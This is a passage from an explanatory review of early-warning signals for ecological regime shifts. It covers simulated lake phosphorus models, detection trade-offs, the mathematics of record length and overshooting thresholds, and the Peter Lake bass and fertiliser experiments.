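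### Twenty years or sixty

The 20 years of warning cited in the previous section come from Contamin and Ellison's abstract, which gives them as the minimum needed to bring the probability of a shift below 5%. That figure cannot apply to farm phosphorus, which needed 35 years of warning even with the rapid response. It fits an input that managers can remove almost at once, such as industrial discharge.

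The paper's worked example of management gives much longer times. A clear lake is receiving phosphorus only from farms when an industrial plant asks to discharge into it. The manager can measure the phosphorus in the lake and the input from farms, but can control only the plant. The discharge may rise steadily while the manager calculates SPEC every year. When the alarm sounds, the manager sets the total input at 90% of its level at that moment, then adjusts the discharge to offset any change from the farms. Across 500 runs of 500 years each, few lakes shifted if the alarm came well over 60 years ahead. The share that shifted rose steeply with later alarms, and at about 30 years nearly every lake shifted.

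The difference lies mainly in what the manager does after the alarm. The 20-year figure applies if the input stops entirely, whereas in the worked example most of it continues. A lake somewhat past its long-run threshold can recover if the input drops to almost nothing, but if managers only stop the increase, the input stays above the threshold while the sediment fills. A remedy that only stops the increase has to begin before the input passes about 1.0 gram, which in the industrial runs was at least 50 years before the shift.

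A sensitivity test in the paper supports this reading. The table gives the share of lakes that shifted despite the manager's intervention as the authors varied one setting at a time.

| Setting varied | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation between and within years | 1.2% | 21% | 53% |
| Farm input at the start (0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 grams) | 10% | 23% | 36% |
| Years for the total input to double (20, 40 or 60) | 35% | 19% | 18% |
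| Caution of the alarm, FAC (5, 10 or 20) | 1.2% | 19% | 67% |
| Input allowed after the alarm (75%, 90% or 100% of its level then) | 2% | 18% | 69% |

When the input was held at its level at the time of the alarm, 69% of lakes shifted, compared with only 2% when it was cut by a quarter. The alarm's sensitivity mattered as much. Lowering FAC from 10 to 5 reduced the share of lakes that shifted from 19% to 1.2%, though it presumably also meant earlier and more costly restrictions on the plant.

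The medium column has the same settings in every row, so its spread from 18% to 23% is due to chance. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the table therefore mean little, including the one between doubling times of 40 and 60 years.

Harvard Forest (2009), the research station where Ellison works, summarised the study with different numbers. The best indicator gives more than 20 years of warning, but under realistic management the intervention has to come at least 25 to 40 years ahead to bring the probability of a shift below 50%. That is a much weaker standard than the 5% in the abstract, so the two sets of numbers do not conflict. The 20 years are best read as the requirement under ideal conditions, for a driver that managers can shut off.

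Ellison returned to the question in an August 2009 talk, "Regime shift interruptus: When do we act?", listed in the Ecological Society of America's *Indicators of Regime Shifts in Ecological Systems* (2009), the programme of a session at its annual meeting. He applied the same kind of indicator, and responses ranging from business as usual to rapid and aggressive, to the lake model and to models of grassland under fire and grazing and of Atlantic Ocean circulation. Even the most aggressive response had to begin more than 20 years before the shift. Slower responses, held back by politics, money and short-term planning, needed up to 50 years. They cost little at first but a great deal over later generations. Ellison gave these figures for the three models together, so they do not show whether managers would have more time with a grassland than with an ocean current. A rapid and aggressive response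 is hard to picture in the Atlantic case, because no single authority controls the climate.

### What a straight line and known parameters leave out

In all the runs that produced the lead times, phosphorus inputs rose in a straight line until managers stepped in. Real inputs jump when a factory opens or a town grows, and a sudden rise can eliminate years of warning. The model also assumes that industrial discharge has no random variation of its own, although real plants have accidents and busy seasons. Some of the 40 years of warning for industrial discharge comes from this assumption. Contamin and Ellison list the fixed schedule of inputs as a limitation, along with the assumption that managers can measure and control the inputs. They left out measurement error because they considered phosphorus in water easy to measure.

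In general, they recommend looking for fast fluctuations where the process behind a shift is fast, as with phosphorus recycling, and slow fluctuations where it is slow, as in ocean circulation. A manager therefore needs a basic understanding of the mechanism before choosing an indicator. They also caution that the indicators may rise less smoothly near other kinds of threshold than in the simulated lake, or may not work at all.

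One record from a real lake suggests their range is at least plausible. *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition* combines data from a lake and its catchment with a model, and reports that variance began to rise 10 to 30 years before the lake became eutrophic. Autocorrelation fell over the same period, the opposite of what critical slowing down predicts. The study attributes the pattern to flickering, in which large disturbances push a lake back and forth between two states before it settles in one. Ten to thirty years would be enough to deal with a factory's discharge if managers acted promptly, but not with farm phosphorus in the model. Those years are also counted from when variance began to rise, not from when an alarm would have been raised.

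The farm results also depend on which remedies the model allows. The simulated managers can change only Fa, the net input to the soil, and not c, the share that washes out. Carpenter told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that reducing soil erosion would help most, and he also recommended wider buffers around lakes and streams, restored wetlands and better manure storage. Such measures reduce the leak directly by lowering c. In the model, a 25% cut in c would reduce the leak by 25% at once, whereas stopping all net additions to the soil would take about 250 years to do the same. Managers therefore need the 35 to 70 years of notice if they act only on fertiliser. They might need much less for a programme against erosion, depending on how fast farmers and landowners could carry it out and how much of the leak it stopped.

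An effective remedy might look like a failure at first. *Researchers Identify Five “Phases of Recovery” for a Nutrient Polluted Lake*, from the UW-Madison Center for Limnology, describes simulations of dramatic phosphorus cuts in Lake Mendota. The modellers found that initial resistance to improvement can be a step towards recovery. A manager who judged the remedy by the first few years of data could abandon it too soon.

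The assumption of known parameters is the hardest one to relax, as it was for the fishery. In *Eutrophication Thresholds*, their final report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Carpenter, Foley and Turner tried to locate the threshold of the real Lake Mendota from 30 years of phosphorus budgets. They estimated only a 3.4% chance that the lake has no threshold, but the range of possible values was too wide for a precise figure, even though the lake's records are among the best in the world. Simulations suggested that they could measure the threshold precisely only if the lake crossed it, which would be an expensive disaster if the crossing came from added phosphorus. Without a precise figure, a manager cannot tell whether an alarm has come 70 years before the shift or 5. Carpenter and colleagues therefore advise reducing phosphorus inputs without waiting for one.

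## Mathematical limits on early alarms and late action

Contamin and Ellison could tune their alarm with hindsight, but a manager has to set one without knowing whether a shift is coming. How early a manager can trust such an alarm depends on the length of the monitoring record and on how quickly the lake recovers from disturbances. That recovery speed also determines how long managers can still act after the driver crosses the threshold.

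### False alarms against missed alarms

A more sensitive alarm catches more of the coming shifts, but it also goes off more often in ecosystems that are in no danger. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) measured this trade-off in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*. Their main test case was a simulated population with random births and deaths that a steadily rising pressure, such as a toxin accumulating in the environment, pushes towards collapse. They sampled it 40 times over 500 time units, which they considered representative of biological monitoring.

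They then fitted two simple models to the record. In one, the recovery rate stays constant, and in the other the system moves steadily towards a threshold. They generated 500 artificial records from each fitted model, so they knew which records came from a system in danger and could count the errors of any alarm rule. One rule calculated Kendall's τ for variance in a sliding window half as long as the record, and sounded an alarm whenever τ exceeded a set level. Lowering that level catches more of the endangered systems but also raises more false alarms at the stable ones. Plotting the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms at every level gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An indicator no better than chance gives a straight diagonal, because a level that catches 50% of the coming collapses also raises false alarms at 50% of the stable systems.

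Kendall's τ spread over nearly its whole range in both groups of systems, when it should have clustered near zero in the stable ones and well above zero in the others. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so a chance rise in variance persists through many windows and looks like a trend.

Boettiger and Hastings compared this rule with one based on how much better the approaching-threshold model fits a record than the constant model does. They tested both rules on the simulated population and on two real records, from water fleas in a laboratory tank and an Antarctic ice core. The table shows the share of coming collapses each rule detected when 5% of stable systems triggered a false alarm.

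| Record | Observations | Caught by rising variance | Caught by comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

Rising variance did no better than chance on either real record. Comparing models did much better and improved with longer records, but with 16 observations it still missed two-thirds of the collapses. Boettiger and Hastings call this a best case, because their artificial records came from the same two models that the method compares.

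Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 lakes, of which 100 are heading for a shift, and its alarms perform as they did for the simulated population. Rising variance would flag 25 of the endangered lakes and 45 of the 900 safe ones, so almost two-thirds of the alarms would be false. The model comparison would flag 61 endangered lakes and 45 safe ones. The agency could lower the false-alarm rate, but only by missing more shifts. Boettiger and Hastings object to the statistical habit of fixing the false-alarm rate at 5% and accepting however many shifts are then missed, since it implies that failing to predict a catastrophe is better than raising a false alarm. Contamin and Ellison made the opposite choice by counting a late alarm five times as heavily as an early one.

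More data reduces errors of this sort, but not all false alarms come from chance. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signals but have no abrupt transition. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also cite work showing that the indicators can rise before changes that are not catastrophic. A longer record would only confirm such a signal, so managers need some knowledge of the ecosystem to judge what it means.

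### How long the record must be

An alarm based on slowing recovery cannot sound until there is enough data to tell a falling recovery rate from chance. Suppose analysts sample a lake n times at an interval δ, over a total time T = nδ. They calculate the lag-1 autocorrelation ρ and convert it into a recovery rate, α = −ln(ρ)/δ, as Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) do in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*. The standard error of ρ is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n). If the sampling interval is short compared with the return time, 1 − ρ² is about 2αδ, and the standard error of α works out at

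√(2α/T)

The result depends on how long the record lasts, not on how many samples it contains, so neither n nor δ appears in it. If a lake takes months to recover from a disturbance, daily samples give hardly more information about its recovery rate than weekly samples over the same period.

In the fold equation from the first section, the recovery rate halves by the time the driver has covered three-quarters of the distance to the threshold. To detect that halving as a difference of two standard errors between an early window and a late one, analysts need each window to last about 48 of the system's original return times. In Contamin and Ellison's lake, where phosphorus leaves the water at 0.85 a year, that is 56 years per window, or more than a century of records. This helps explain why their best indicators measured bursts of phosphorus from the sediment instead of slower recovery.

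*Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* (Brock and Carpenter, 2012) makes the same point without assuming a particular model. Sampling more often within a fixed period gives an increasingly exact estimate of the random shocks, but only a longer record gives a precise estimate of the forces that pull the system back. The paper's indicator is a form of variance estimated separately for each level of phosphorus. In a simulated lake whose soil phosphorus rose over 10,000 steps, the indicator began to climb at least 5 steps before the steepest part of the shift. The model's rates appear to be annual and each step is a tenth of a time unit, so 5 steps are about six months. In 1,000 runs that ended before the shift, the uncertainty of the indicator also grew as the transition approached.

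In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) tested how a system's speed affects warnings by simulating a harvested resource, among other models, and varying how fast it responded to everything. They ran the model 100 times at each speed and kept the last 2,500 points before the shift. They then checked whether variance or autocorrelation rose more than in artificial records made by randomizing the phases of the same fluctuations. About 90% of runs gave a significant warning at full speed, but only about 40% did at a fifth of that speed, although the records had the same number of points. That number was more than 60 times as many as in Boettiger and Hastings's records.

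A fast driver has a similar effect, because warnings depend on the speed of the system relative to the driver. Van der Bolt and colleagues raised the harvest from 1.6 to 2.8 at different rates, sampling at a fixed interval. When the increase took 4,000 steps, every run gave a warning. When it took 500, between 60% and 68% did, depending on the indicator. In the simulated epidemics of *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, the indicators also performed poorly when conditions changed quickly and the system had had little time to settle after the first wave.

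Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, found that a faster-changing driver can make the warning signal stronger. They simulated harvested populations under ten rates of increase in harvesting and one constant rate, with 100 runs of each. When they analysed only the last 240 counts before collapse, faster increases gave stronger trends in the indicators. When they used each record from the start, slower increases gave stronger trends.

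The two results are consistent. A slow driver changes little over a fixed number of years, so the change in recovery rate is small and hard to detect. But a slow driver allows many more observations over the whole approach to the threshold. Van der Bolt and colleagues found fast drivers harder to detect even with equal numbers of data points, but each of their records covered the entire loss of stability, so the records with fast drivers spanned less time.

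Clements and Ozgul liken the fixed-length case to an agency analysing the records it already has, and the other case to monitoring that continues into the future. For the agency, a strong trend may mean that the driver is changing fast and little time remains, while a weak trend may mean only that the record is too short. Clements and Ozgul computed their indicators up to 10 time steps before collapse, so the trends they report are for an alarm that gives very little notice. A manager who needed more notice would have to decide from a shorter record with a weaker trend.

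### Forecasting the date

Managers would find a date for reaching the threshold more useful than an alarm, and analysts may be able to estimate one from the fold equation. The recovery rate in that equation is 2√r, where r is the distance left to the threshold, so its square is 4r. If the driver moves at a steady pace, the squared rate falls in a straight line to zero at the threshold. Analysts can estimate the recovery rate in a moving window, square it, fit a line and extend the line to zero to estimate the date.

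Small errors in the estimated recovery rate cause large errors in the forecast date of collapse. Suppose the rate is 2.0 in year 0 and 1.41 in year 50. The squares are 4 and 2, and a straight line through them reaches zero in year 100, which is the forecast date. An error of 20% in the estimate for year 50 is typical for a window of 50 return times. It would move the forecast to year 74 if the estimate is too low and to year 179 if it is too high. Managers who needed 45 years to restore a shoreline would know in year 50 only that they had between 24 and 129 years left.

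Ashwin and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether a shift will come within a set period. They extend the fitted line to the end of the period and predict a shift if its value there lies below a chosen level. They score the predictions with ROC curves, using simulations in which the driver ends up either short of the threshold or beyond it. The method can work well when the driver moves steadily in one direction, but they show three ways in which it fails:

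- The driver changes course, so that the past trend says little about the future.
- The system is still too far from the threshold for the squared recovery rate to follow a straight line.
- The process that recovers most slowly today is not the one that will lose its stability, so the indicator tracks the wrong process.

In each case the line may fit the past data closely, but Ashwin and colleagues stress that a good fit, even over a long period, does not guarantee that the trend will continue.

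Early warning fails worst when one collapse sets off another. Ashwin and colleagues simulate a slow system that drives a faster one. The faster system can tip while the slow one is collapsing, and its warning then lasts only about as long as that collapse. If a driver took a century to push the slow system to its threshold and the collapse took five years, managers of the faster system would get a few years' notice at most, however good their records for the preceding century.

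In a June 2026 review, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes write that neural networks trained on simulated shifts can detect patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. They also conclude that a detectable signal shows a system is becoming unstable, but not exactly when it will shift. Better detectors do not remove the obstacles that Ashwin and colleagues describe. A network trained on steadily rising drivers provides no more information than a fitted line about whether a real driver will speed up next year.

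### How far past the threshold managers can go

An alarm that comes after the threshold is crossed can still leave time to act, as the ten-year grace period in the simulated fishery showed. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how far and for how long a driver can exceed a threshold without causing a shift.

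Near a fold, and in suitable units, the state x of a system follows

dx/dt = x² + μ(t)

This is the earlier fold equation with the sign of x reversed, and μ is the distance by which the driver has passed the threshold. While μ is negative, there is a stable state at −√(−μ) and an unstable one at +√(−μ). When μ is positive there is neither, and x grows without limit, which represents the shift. Suppose managers turn the driver around so that it peaks at time zero:

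μ(t) = a − bt²

Here a is the peak excess, and b measures how sharply the driver turns. To find the boundary between recovery and collapse, we can try a straight-line solution, x = kt. The equation becomes k = k²t² + a − bt², which holds at all times only if k² = b and k = a. So when a = √b, x = √b·t is a solution. It follows the stable state long before the peak and the unstable state long after, so it lies exactly between recovery and collapse.

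If a² is less than b, the system recovers. The proof uses a line x = kt whose slope k is between a and √b. Long before the peak, the stable state lies below this line. Wherever the system reaches the line, its rate of change is a − (b − k²)t², which is at most a and so less than k. The line rises faster than the system there, so the system cannot cross it. Long after the peak, the line lies below the unstable state, so the system returns to the stable one. If a² is greater than b, the system climbs through the line x = √b·t and collapses.

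The driver exceeds the threshold while bt² is less than a, which lasts for a time t_e = 2√(a/b). Squaring this gives b = 4a/t_e², so the condition a² < b becomes

a × t_e² < 4

An excess of 0.01 can last almost 20 time units and an excess of 0.04 almost 10, so quadrupling the excess halves the time available.

A manager needs the rule in measurable units. Let D be how far below the threshold the driver stood at some earlier time, and τ the return time at that level. The rule then becomes

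(peak excess / D) × (duration / τ)² < 16

| Peak excess as a share of D | Longest duration in return times | If the return time is 1 month | If the return time is 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 3 years 4 months | 40 years |
| 4% | 20 | 1 year 8 months | 20 years |
| 25% | 8 | 8 months | 8 years |

The rule is an approximation that applies when the driver exceeds the threshold only slightly, changes slowly compared with the system, and rises and falls along a parabola. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber checked it on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the region reflects too much sunlight. The model's threshold is a reflected share of about 0.53, and today's share is 0.47. When the share peaked 0.005 above the threshold, the monsoon survived about 30 years above it. When the share peaked 0.02 above, the monsoon survived about 15 years, as the rule predicts.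 They present these figures as an illustration, not as guidance for policy.

The rule shortens the 7.5 years of warning that managers needed in the first section's worked example. The driver there follows a parabola because its rate changes evenly from rise to fall. If the lake's return time was one year when the driver was 10 units short of the threshold, the driver can peak about 2 units beyond the threshold and stay above it for about 9 years, so 5.5 years of warning are enough. If the return time was one month, the driver must peak less than 0.2 units beyond the threshold, and the warning needed falls by only about two months.

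All of this assumes that managers know where the threshold is. In the same example, with a return time of one year, a plan that lets the driver peak 1 unit above the supposed threshold gives a product of 4, well within the limit of 16. If the threshold is really 2 units lower than they think, the excess is 3 units and lasts longer, so the product is about 45 and the plan ends in collapse. Carpenter and colleagues could not pin down Lake Mendota's threshold with 30 years of data, so few managers could rely on an overshoot calculated this way.

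Random shocks add to the risk because they can tip a system before the driver reaches the threshold. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber find that the rule holds if the shocks are weak relative to how fast the driver reverses. If they are strong, collapse becomes almost certain. Managers who bring a driver down slowly also give the shocks more time to act.

### Slow shifts as extra time

The permitted duration of an overshoot grows in proportion to the return time, so slow systems tolerate long overshoots. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) applied the rule to simple models of four parts of the climate system, with thresholds taken from earlier estimates, and all four models agreed well with it. The ice cap and the Atlantic overturning circulation, the current that carries warm water north, could survive an overshoot of several centuries.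 The monsoon and the Amazon forest could survive only decades or a few years.

In the Atlantic model, a higher peak in warming did less harm than a lower one because it was shorter. The model's threshold is 4°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. In one run, warming peaked at 5°C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, and the circulation collapsed from 9 to 2 sverdrups (a unit of ocean flow). In another, warming peaked at 6°C but settled within 1,150 years, and the circulation weakened strongly at first, then recovered.

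Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues describe a slow system beyond its threshold as living on borrowed time. In their illustration, warming crosses the threshold in year 50, and a fast system tips almost at once, while a slow one does not tip fully until about year 100. The same kind of delay allowed a late rescue in the simulated fishery. For much of those fifty years, the monitoring data would show little cause for alarm. A safe return also requires some time below the threshold. In the Atlantic model, the circulation turned towards recovery only once warming had fallen below 4°C.

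The slowness that prolongs the grace period also weakens the warning. By the earlier estimate, analysts need a record twelve times as long to detect a halving of the recovery rate in a lake with a return time of one year as in a lake with a return time of one month. In the worked example, managers of the slower lake had roughly two more years to act. In slow systems, managers may do better to measure the driver itself and compare it with an estimated threshold than to wait for a statistical signal.

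### Managing away the signal

Managers often try to keep an ecosystem steady, for example by restocking a lake after a poor year for fish. This can remove the fluctuations on which a warning depends. Suppose that a fish stock follows the original fold equation, dx/dt = r − x², and starts at x = 1 with r = 1. Managers add or remove fish in proportion to the gap between the stock and its original level:

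dx/dt = r − x² + 2(1 − x)

The stock's recovery rate under this policy is 2√(3 + r). It falls only from 4 to 3.46 by the time r reaches zero, the point at which an unmanaged stock would lose its stable state. Variance rises by only about 15% over that range, too little to trigger any alarm based on variance, whereas in the unmanaged stock it would grow without limit.

The policy protects the fish while it lasts, but it lets the driver move past the unmanaged threshold unnoticed, which uses up the margin of safety. At r = −0.5 the stock is down to 58% of its original level and seems stable. If a budget cut then ended the restocking, the warning lead time would start that day, and the stock would collapse within about 3 time units, or some six times its original return time, unless managers reduced the driver very quickly.

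## Whole-lake experiments that acted on warnings

On a small lake in northern Michigan, ecologists added fish to push the food web from one state into another while they tracked early-warning indicators. The same group later fertilised lakes until algae bloomed, and in one lake they stopped once the indicators had crossed limits they had set beforehand. Pace (2017), in *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss*, presents both kinds of experiment as tests of the theory that variance rises and autocorrelation approaches one before some abrupt changes. The halted fertilisation also tested whether acting on an alarm works in a real lake.

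Researchers did most of this work in Peter Lake and left neighbouring Paul Lake alone as a reference. According to *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019), the two were basins of one hourglass-shaped lake until researchers divided it with an earthen dike. Peter covers 2.7 hectares and Paul 1.7. Water flows from Paul into Peter, so fertiliser added to Peter does not drain into Paul. Both lakes have the same weather, so a change that appears only in Peter probably comes from the experiment.

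### Adding bass to Peter Lake

In 2008 minnows and other small fish dominated Peter Lake, which held only 39 of the adult largemouth bass that prey on them. Paul Lake was already full of bass. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues expected more bass to make Peter Lake like Paul Lake. The small fish would hide in the shallows, gather in shoals and eventually become scarce. Larger water fleas, which small fish eat, would then increase and graze on the algae, and the amounts of both would rise and fall until the new food web settled.

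The team added 12 bass on 11 July 2008, 15 more on 18 June 2009 and another 15 on 22 July, which roughly doubled the number of adults. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young bass. For three summers the researchers monitored small fish, zooplankton and algae every day in both lakes. Every five minutes, floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment that shows how much algae the water contains. The table shows when the chlorophyll indicators in Peter Lake behaved as the theory predicts. The team calculated every indicator except the spectral ratio from daily values over the preceding 28 days.

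| Indicator | When it changed in Peter Lake |
|---|---|
| Spectral ratio (slow against fast fluctuations) | Late 2008, much of 2009, first half of 2010 |
| Variance | Most of 2009, early 2010 |
| Autocorrelation close to one | About 29 June to 3 August 2009; until about 29 July 2010 |
| Recovery rate close to zero | 4 to 29 July 2009; until 25 July 2010 |
| Skewness | High in 2009, swinging from low to high in 2010 |

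By 18 August 2010 the two lakes had similar amounts of small fish, zooplankton and chlorophyll. The recovery rate had first come close to zero about 13 months earlier, and Carpenter and colleagues report more than a year of warning. They were measuring algae, three steps down the food chain from the bass, and did not know the exact mechanism of the shift, which is encouraging for managers who cannot monitor everything. But they measured the warning time to the end of the shift, which was already under way when the indicators changed.

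Stopping the bass additions at the first alarm would probably not have averted this shift. The team added its last bass on 22 July 2009, less than three weeks after the recovery rate came close to zero, and the food web kept changing for another year as the young bass grew large enough to eat fish. A manager who wanted to keep the minnows would have had to remove bass soon after the alarm. The team did not try this. It had not designed the experiment to test whether a shift could be reversed, and it named that as a key question for later field experiments. Seven years after the first additions, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nature's critical warning system*, bass still dominated Peter Lake. Carpenter said such a predator is "very hard to dislodge".

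### Stopping the fertiliser

In the summer of 2015 the group tested reversal with cyanobacteria, the blue-green algae that form toxic blooms, instead of fish. *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (Pace, Batt and colleagues) compared three lakes. The group fertilised Peter Lake until the indicators crossed the preset limits, left Paul Lake unfertilised, and fertilised a third lake continuously.

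Sensors in Peter and Paul began recording every five minutes on 9 May. Each lake had two, so that one could fill gaps left by the other. From 1 June the team added phosphorus and nitrogen to the surface of Peter Lake every day. The daily dose was constant at 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre, or only about 80 grams for the whole lake, and the lake gradually became richer in nutrients as the phosphorus built up.

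The researchers calculated the indicators in rolling windows and compared them with those of Paul Lake, the reference lake, by quickest detection. Analysts update this sequential test with each new observation instead of waiting for a complete record. Carpenter, Batt and colleagues (2015) used it with 28-day windows in an earlier fertilisation of Peter Lake, described in *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms*. An indicator counted as raised when it was more than two standard deviations above its level in the reference lake.

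A simple version shows how such a test works. Let z be the distance of today's indicator above the reference level, in standard deviations, and assume that its values follow a normal distribution. Today's value is then

Λ = e^(2z − 2)

times as likely if the indicator has risen by two standard deviations as if it has not risen at all. A standard procedure, named after Shiryaev and Roberts, combines these daily ratios into a running score:

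R(today) = (1 + R(yesterday)) × Λ(today)

Analysts sound the alarm when R passes a limit. The table follows an invented week with a limit of 1,000.

| Day | z | Λ | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 124 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 46 |
| 6 | 2 | 7.4 | 347 |
| 7 | 2 | 7.4 | 2,572 (alarm) |

A single high day is not enough for an alarm, and the low value on day 5 removes only some of the evidence. The limit also controls false alarms. If nothing has changed, R grows by one a day on average, so at least 1,000 days pass on average before a false alarm. This holds only if each day's value is independent of the last, but values from overlapping 28-day windows are not, so false alarms come sooner. Tracking several indicators at once also makes them come sooner.

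On 29 June, after four weeks, the team stopped fertilising Peter Lake because the indicators had crossed their limits. By then it had added about 84 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre. If none of it settled, this would raise the concentration in a surface layer 3 metres deep by 28 micrograms per litre, from the lake's usual 10 to 15 up to 38 to 43.

Algae in Peter Lake then declined quickly, and conditions became similar to those in the unfertilised lake, according to the University of Virginia news release *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* (UVA Today). A large bloom formed in the continuously fertilised lake. Pace, who led the study, said the system detected warnings more than two weeks before the bloom.

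The third lake stands in for what would have happened without the halt. Managers who act on a warning and succeed never see that outcome. The comparison is imperfect because lakes respond differently to the same treatment. In the earlier fertilisation, Carpenter and colleagues gave the same daily dose to Peter Lake and to Tuesday Lake, whose water is stained brown. Peter bloomed after 70 days, but Tuesday did not bloom. Peter's bloom in that experiment is therefore supporting evidence that it would have bloomed again in 2015 without the halt.

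The fertiliser experiment is good evidence that prompt action can stop a bloom, but it did not test whether it can prevent a shift that lasts for decades. Batt and colleagues say the experiment resembles a model in which extra nutrients tip algae and their grazers from a steady state into regular oscillations. They distinguish this from the fold in the earlier phosphorus models, where phosphorus stored in the sediment keeps the lake turbid. Four weeks of fertiliser left little time for such a store to build up in Peter Lake. The bass experiment did produce a lasting shift, but nobody intervened.

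### Six fertilised lakes and one without a bloom

The group also pooled six fertilisations, counting each lake in each year separately, and blooms followed in five of them. *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole-lake experiments* (2018) reports that in every case at least one indicator gave a warning, 1 to 57 days before chlorophyll peaked. A conference version, *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017), had reported warnings in all but one case, 1 to 61 days ahead, so the result depends somewhat on the details of the analysis.

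Some of these warnings came too late to prevent a bloom. A bloom is already well developed the day before its peak, so one day's notice is enough to close a beach, while 57 days leaves time for much more. The 2018 paper says only that the notice may allow managers to inform the public or intervene "in some instances". Wilkinson and colleagues also found more warning signals before larger blooms, which is useful because those do the most harm.

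Counting a success whenever at least one indicator rises is generous. Suppose a team tracks two statistics for each of four measurements, and each of the eight has a 20% chance of rising by luck before the peak. If they rise independently, at least one will rise 83% of the time. All five blooms would then have a "warning" about 40% of the time even if the indicators carried no information.

In Tuesday Lake, whether the forecast was correct depended on the alarm rule. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2015 that autocorrelation there rose significantly about 14 days after fertilisation began, although no bloom of cyanobacteria followed. The standard deviation did not rise until day 80, along with a modest increase in chlorophyll. They count this as a correct forecast of no bloom, because they read the two statistics together and only one had risen early. A rule requiring only one indicator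 would have raised a false alarm on day 14. In Peter Lake both statistics rose more than 55 days before the bloom, so requiring both worked there too. But two lakes are too few to show that this rule generally works, and the researchers could compare the rules with outcomes they already knew.

### Maps and a later fertilisation

All the indicators so far come from measurements at one place over time, so they can't show anything until the rolling window fills. Mapping the whole lake may avoid this wait. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) used a mobile sensor platform to measure cyanobacteria across a fertilised lake. According to the LTER Network, a US long-term ecological research programme, the study took two years, and the researchers added nutrients to Peter Lake in the first year.

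A spatial indicator compares different points on the same map instead of different days at the same point. A patch of extra algae lasts for roughly the return time 1/α, where α is the recovery rate. During that time currents spread it over a distance of about

√(D/α)

where D is the strength of mixing. If the recovery rate falls to a quarter of its original value, patches last four times as long and grow twice as wide. Neighbouring points then resemble each other more, which raises spatial autocorrelation, and the differences across the lake grow, which raises spatial variance. Butitta and colleagues saw both changes before the bloom, as well as a change in a new index based on extreme values. They saw none of these in the unfertilised reference lake. They had reason to doubt that the method would work at all, since mixing can overwhelm the patterns that living things create in water.

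Spatial indicators did less well in a later fertilisation. Buelo, Pace and colleagues, in *Evaluating temporal and spatial early warning statistics of algal blooms*, compared them with time-series indicators in one whole-lake experiment. The spatial indicators overlapped with those of the reference lake and did not change consistently before the bloom. Among the time-series indicators, the standard deviation changed consistently for three of four measured variables. It set off alarms 2.5 to 8.3 times as often when the lake was heading for a bloom as when it was not. Autocorrelation set off far fewer alarms, and they were no more frequent before a bloom than at other times for any variable. This fits poorly with the 2015 experiment, because Batt and colleagues name increased autocorrelation as the warning that led the team to stop.

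If only one lake in ten is heading for a shift, as in the previous section's example, even alarms based on the standard deviation would be right only about 22% to 48% of the time. Five of the six fertilisations led to a bloom, so an alarm that went off at random during them would have been right 83% of the time.

*Measuring resilience and stability with dissolved oxygen and pH data* covers five years of nutrient additions, some of which led to no bloom and others to substantial ones. It reports that when algae increased, oxygen in the water rose above 120% of saturation and pH often exceeded 9. Ordinary sensors measure both, so they are a cheap way to tell whether a lake already has a lot of algae, but a manager needs a warning some weeks earlier.

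Managers may not need very frequent measurements to calculate the statistics. Batt and colleagues recalculated autocorrelation in the 2015 data at several sampling intervals, and the gap between Peter and Paul widened sharply at every one. The theory in the previous section predicts roughly this, since how precisely analysts can estimate the recovery rate depends mainly on how long the record is.

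### Conditions that favoured success

The 2015 halt is the strongest evidence that acting on an alarm can work. The team set its limits before the alarm came, monitored a real lake instead of a model, and had an unfertilised lake and a continuously fertilised lake for comparison. But it was a single trial in one lake over one summer, and almost everything about it made success easier than it would be for a manager.

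Most importantly, the researchers were adding the fertiliser themselves, so they could stop without a permit, vote or negotiation. Daily data let them detect the warning promptly, they had already set a rule for when to stop, and the algae responded quickly. The intervention lag was therefore probably a matter of days, so two weeks of warning were ample.

The same two weeks would be barely enough for a town whose sewage was feeding the bloom. Suppose officials took a week to confirm the alarm and a month to divert the sewage, and phosphorus in the lake then fell as fast as it had been rising. By the formula in the first section, they would need 7 + 30/4, or 14.5 days of warning. If confirming the alarm took a month, they would need more than five weeks. Two weeks would be far too short for phosphorus that leaks out of farm soil for decades.

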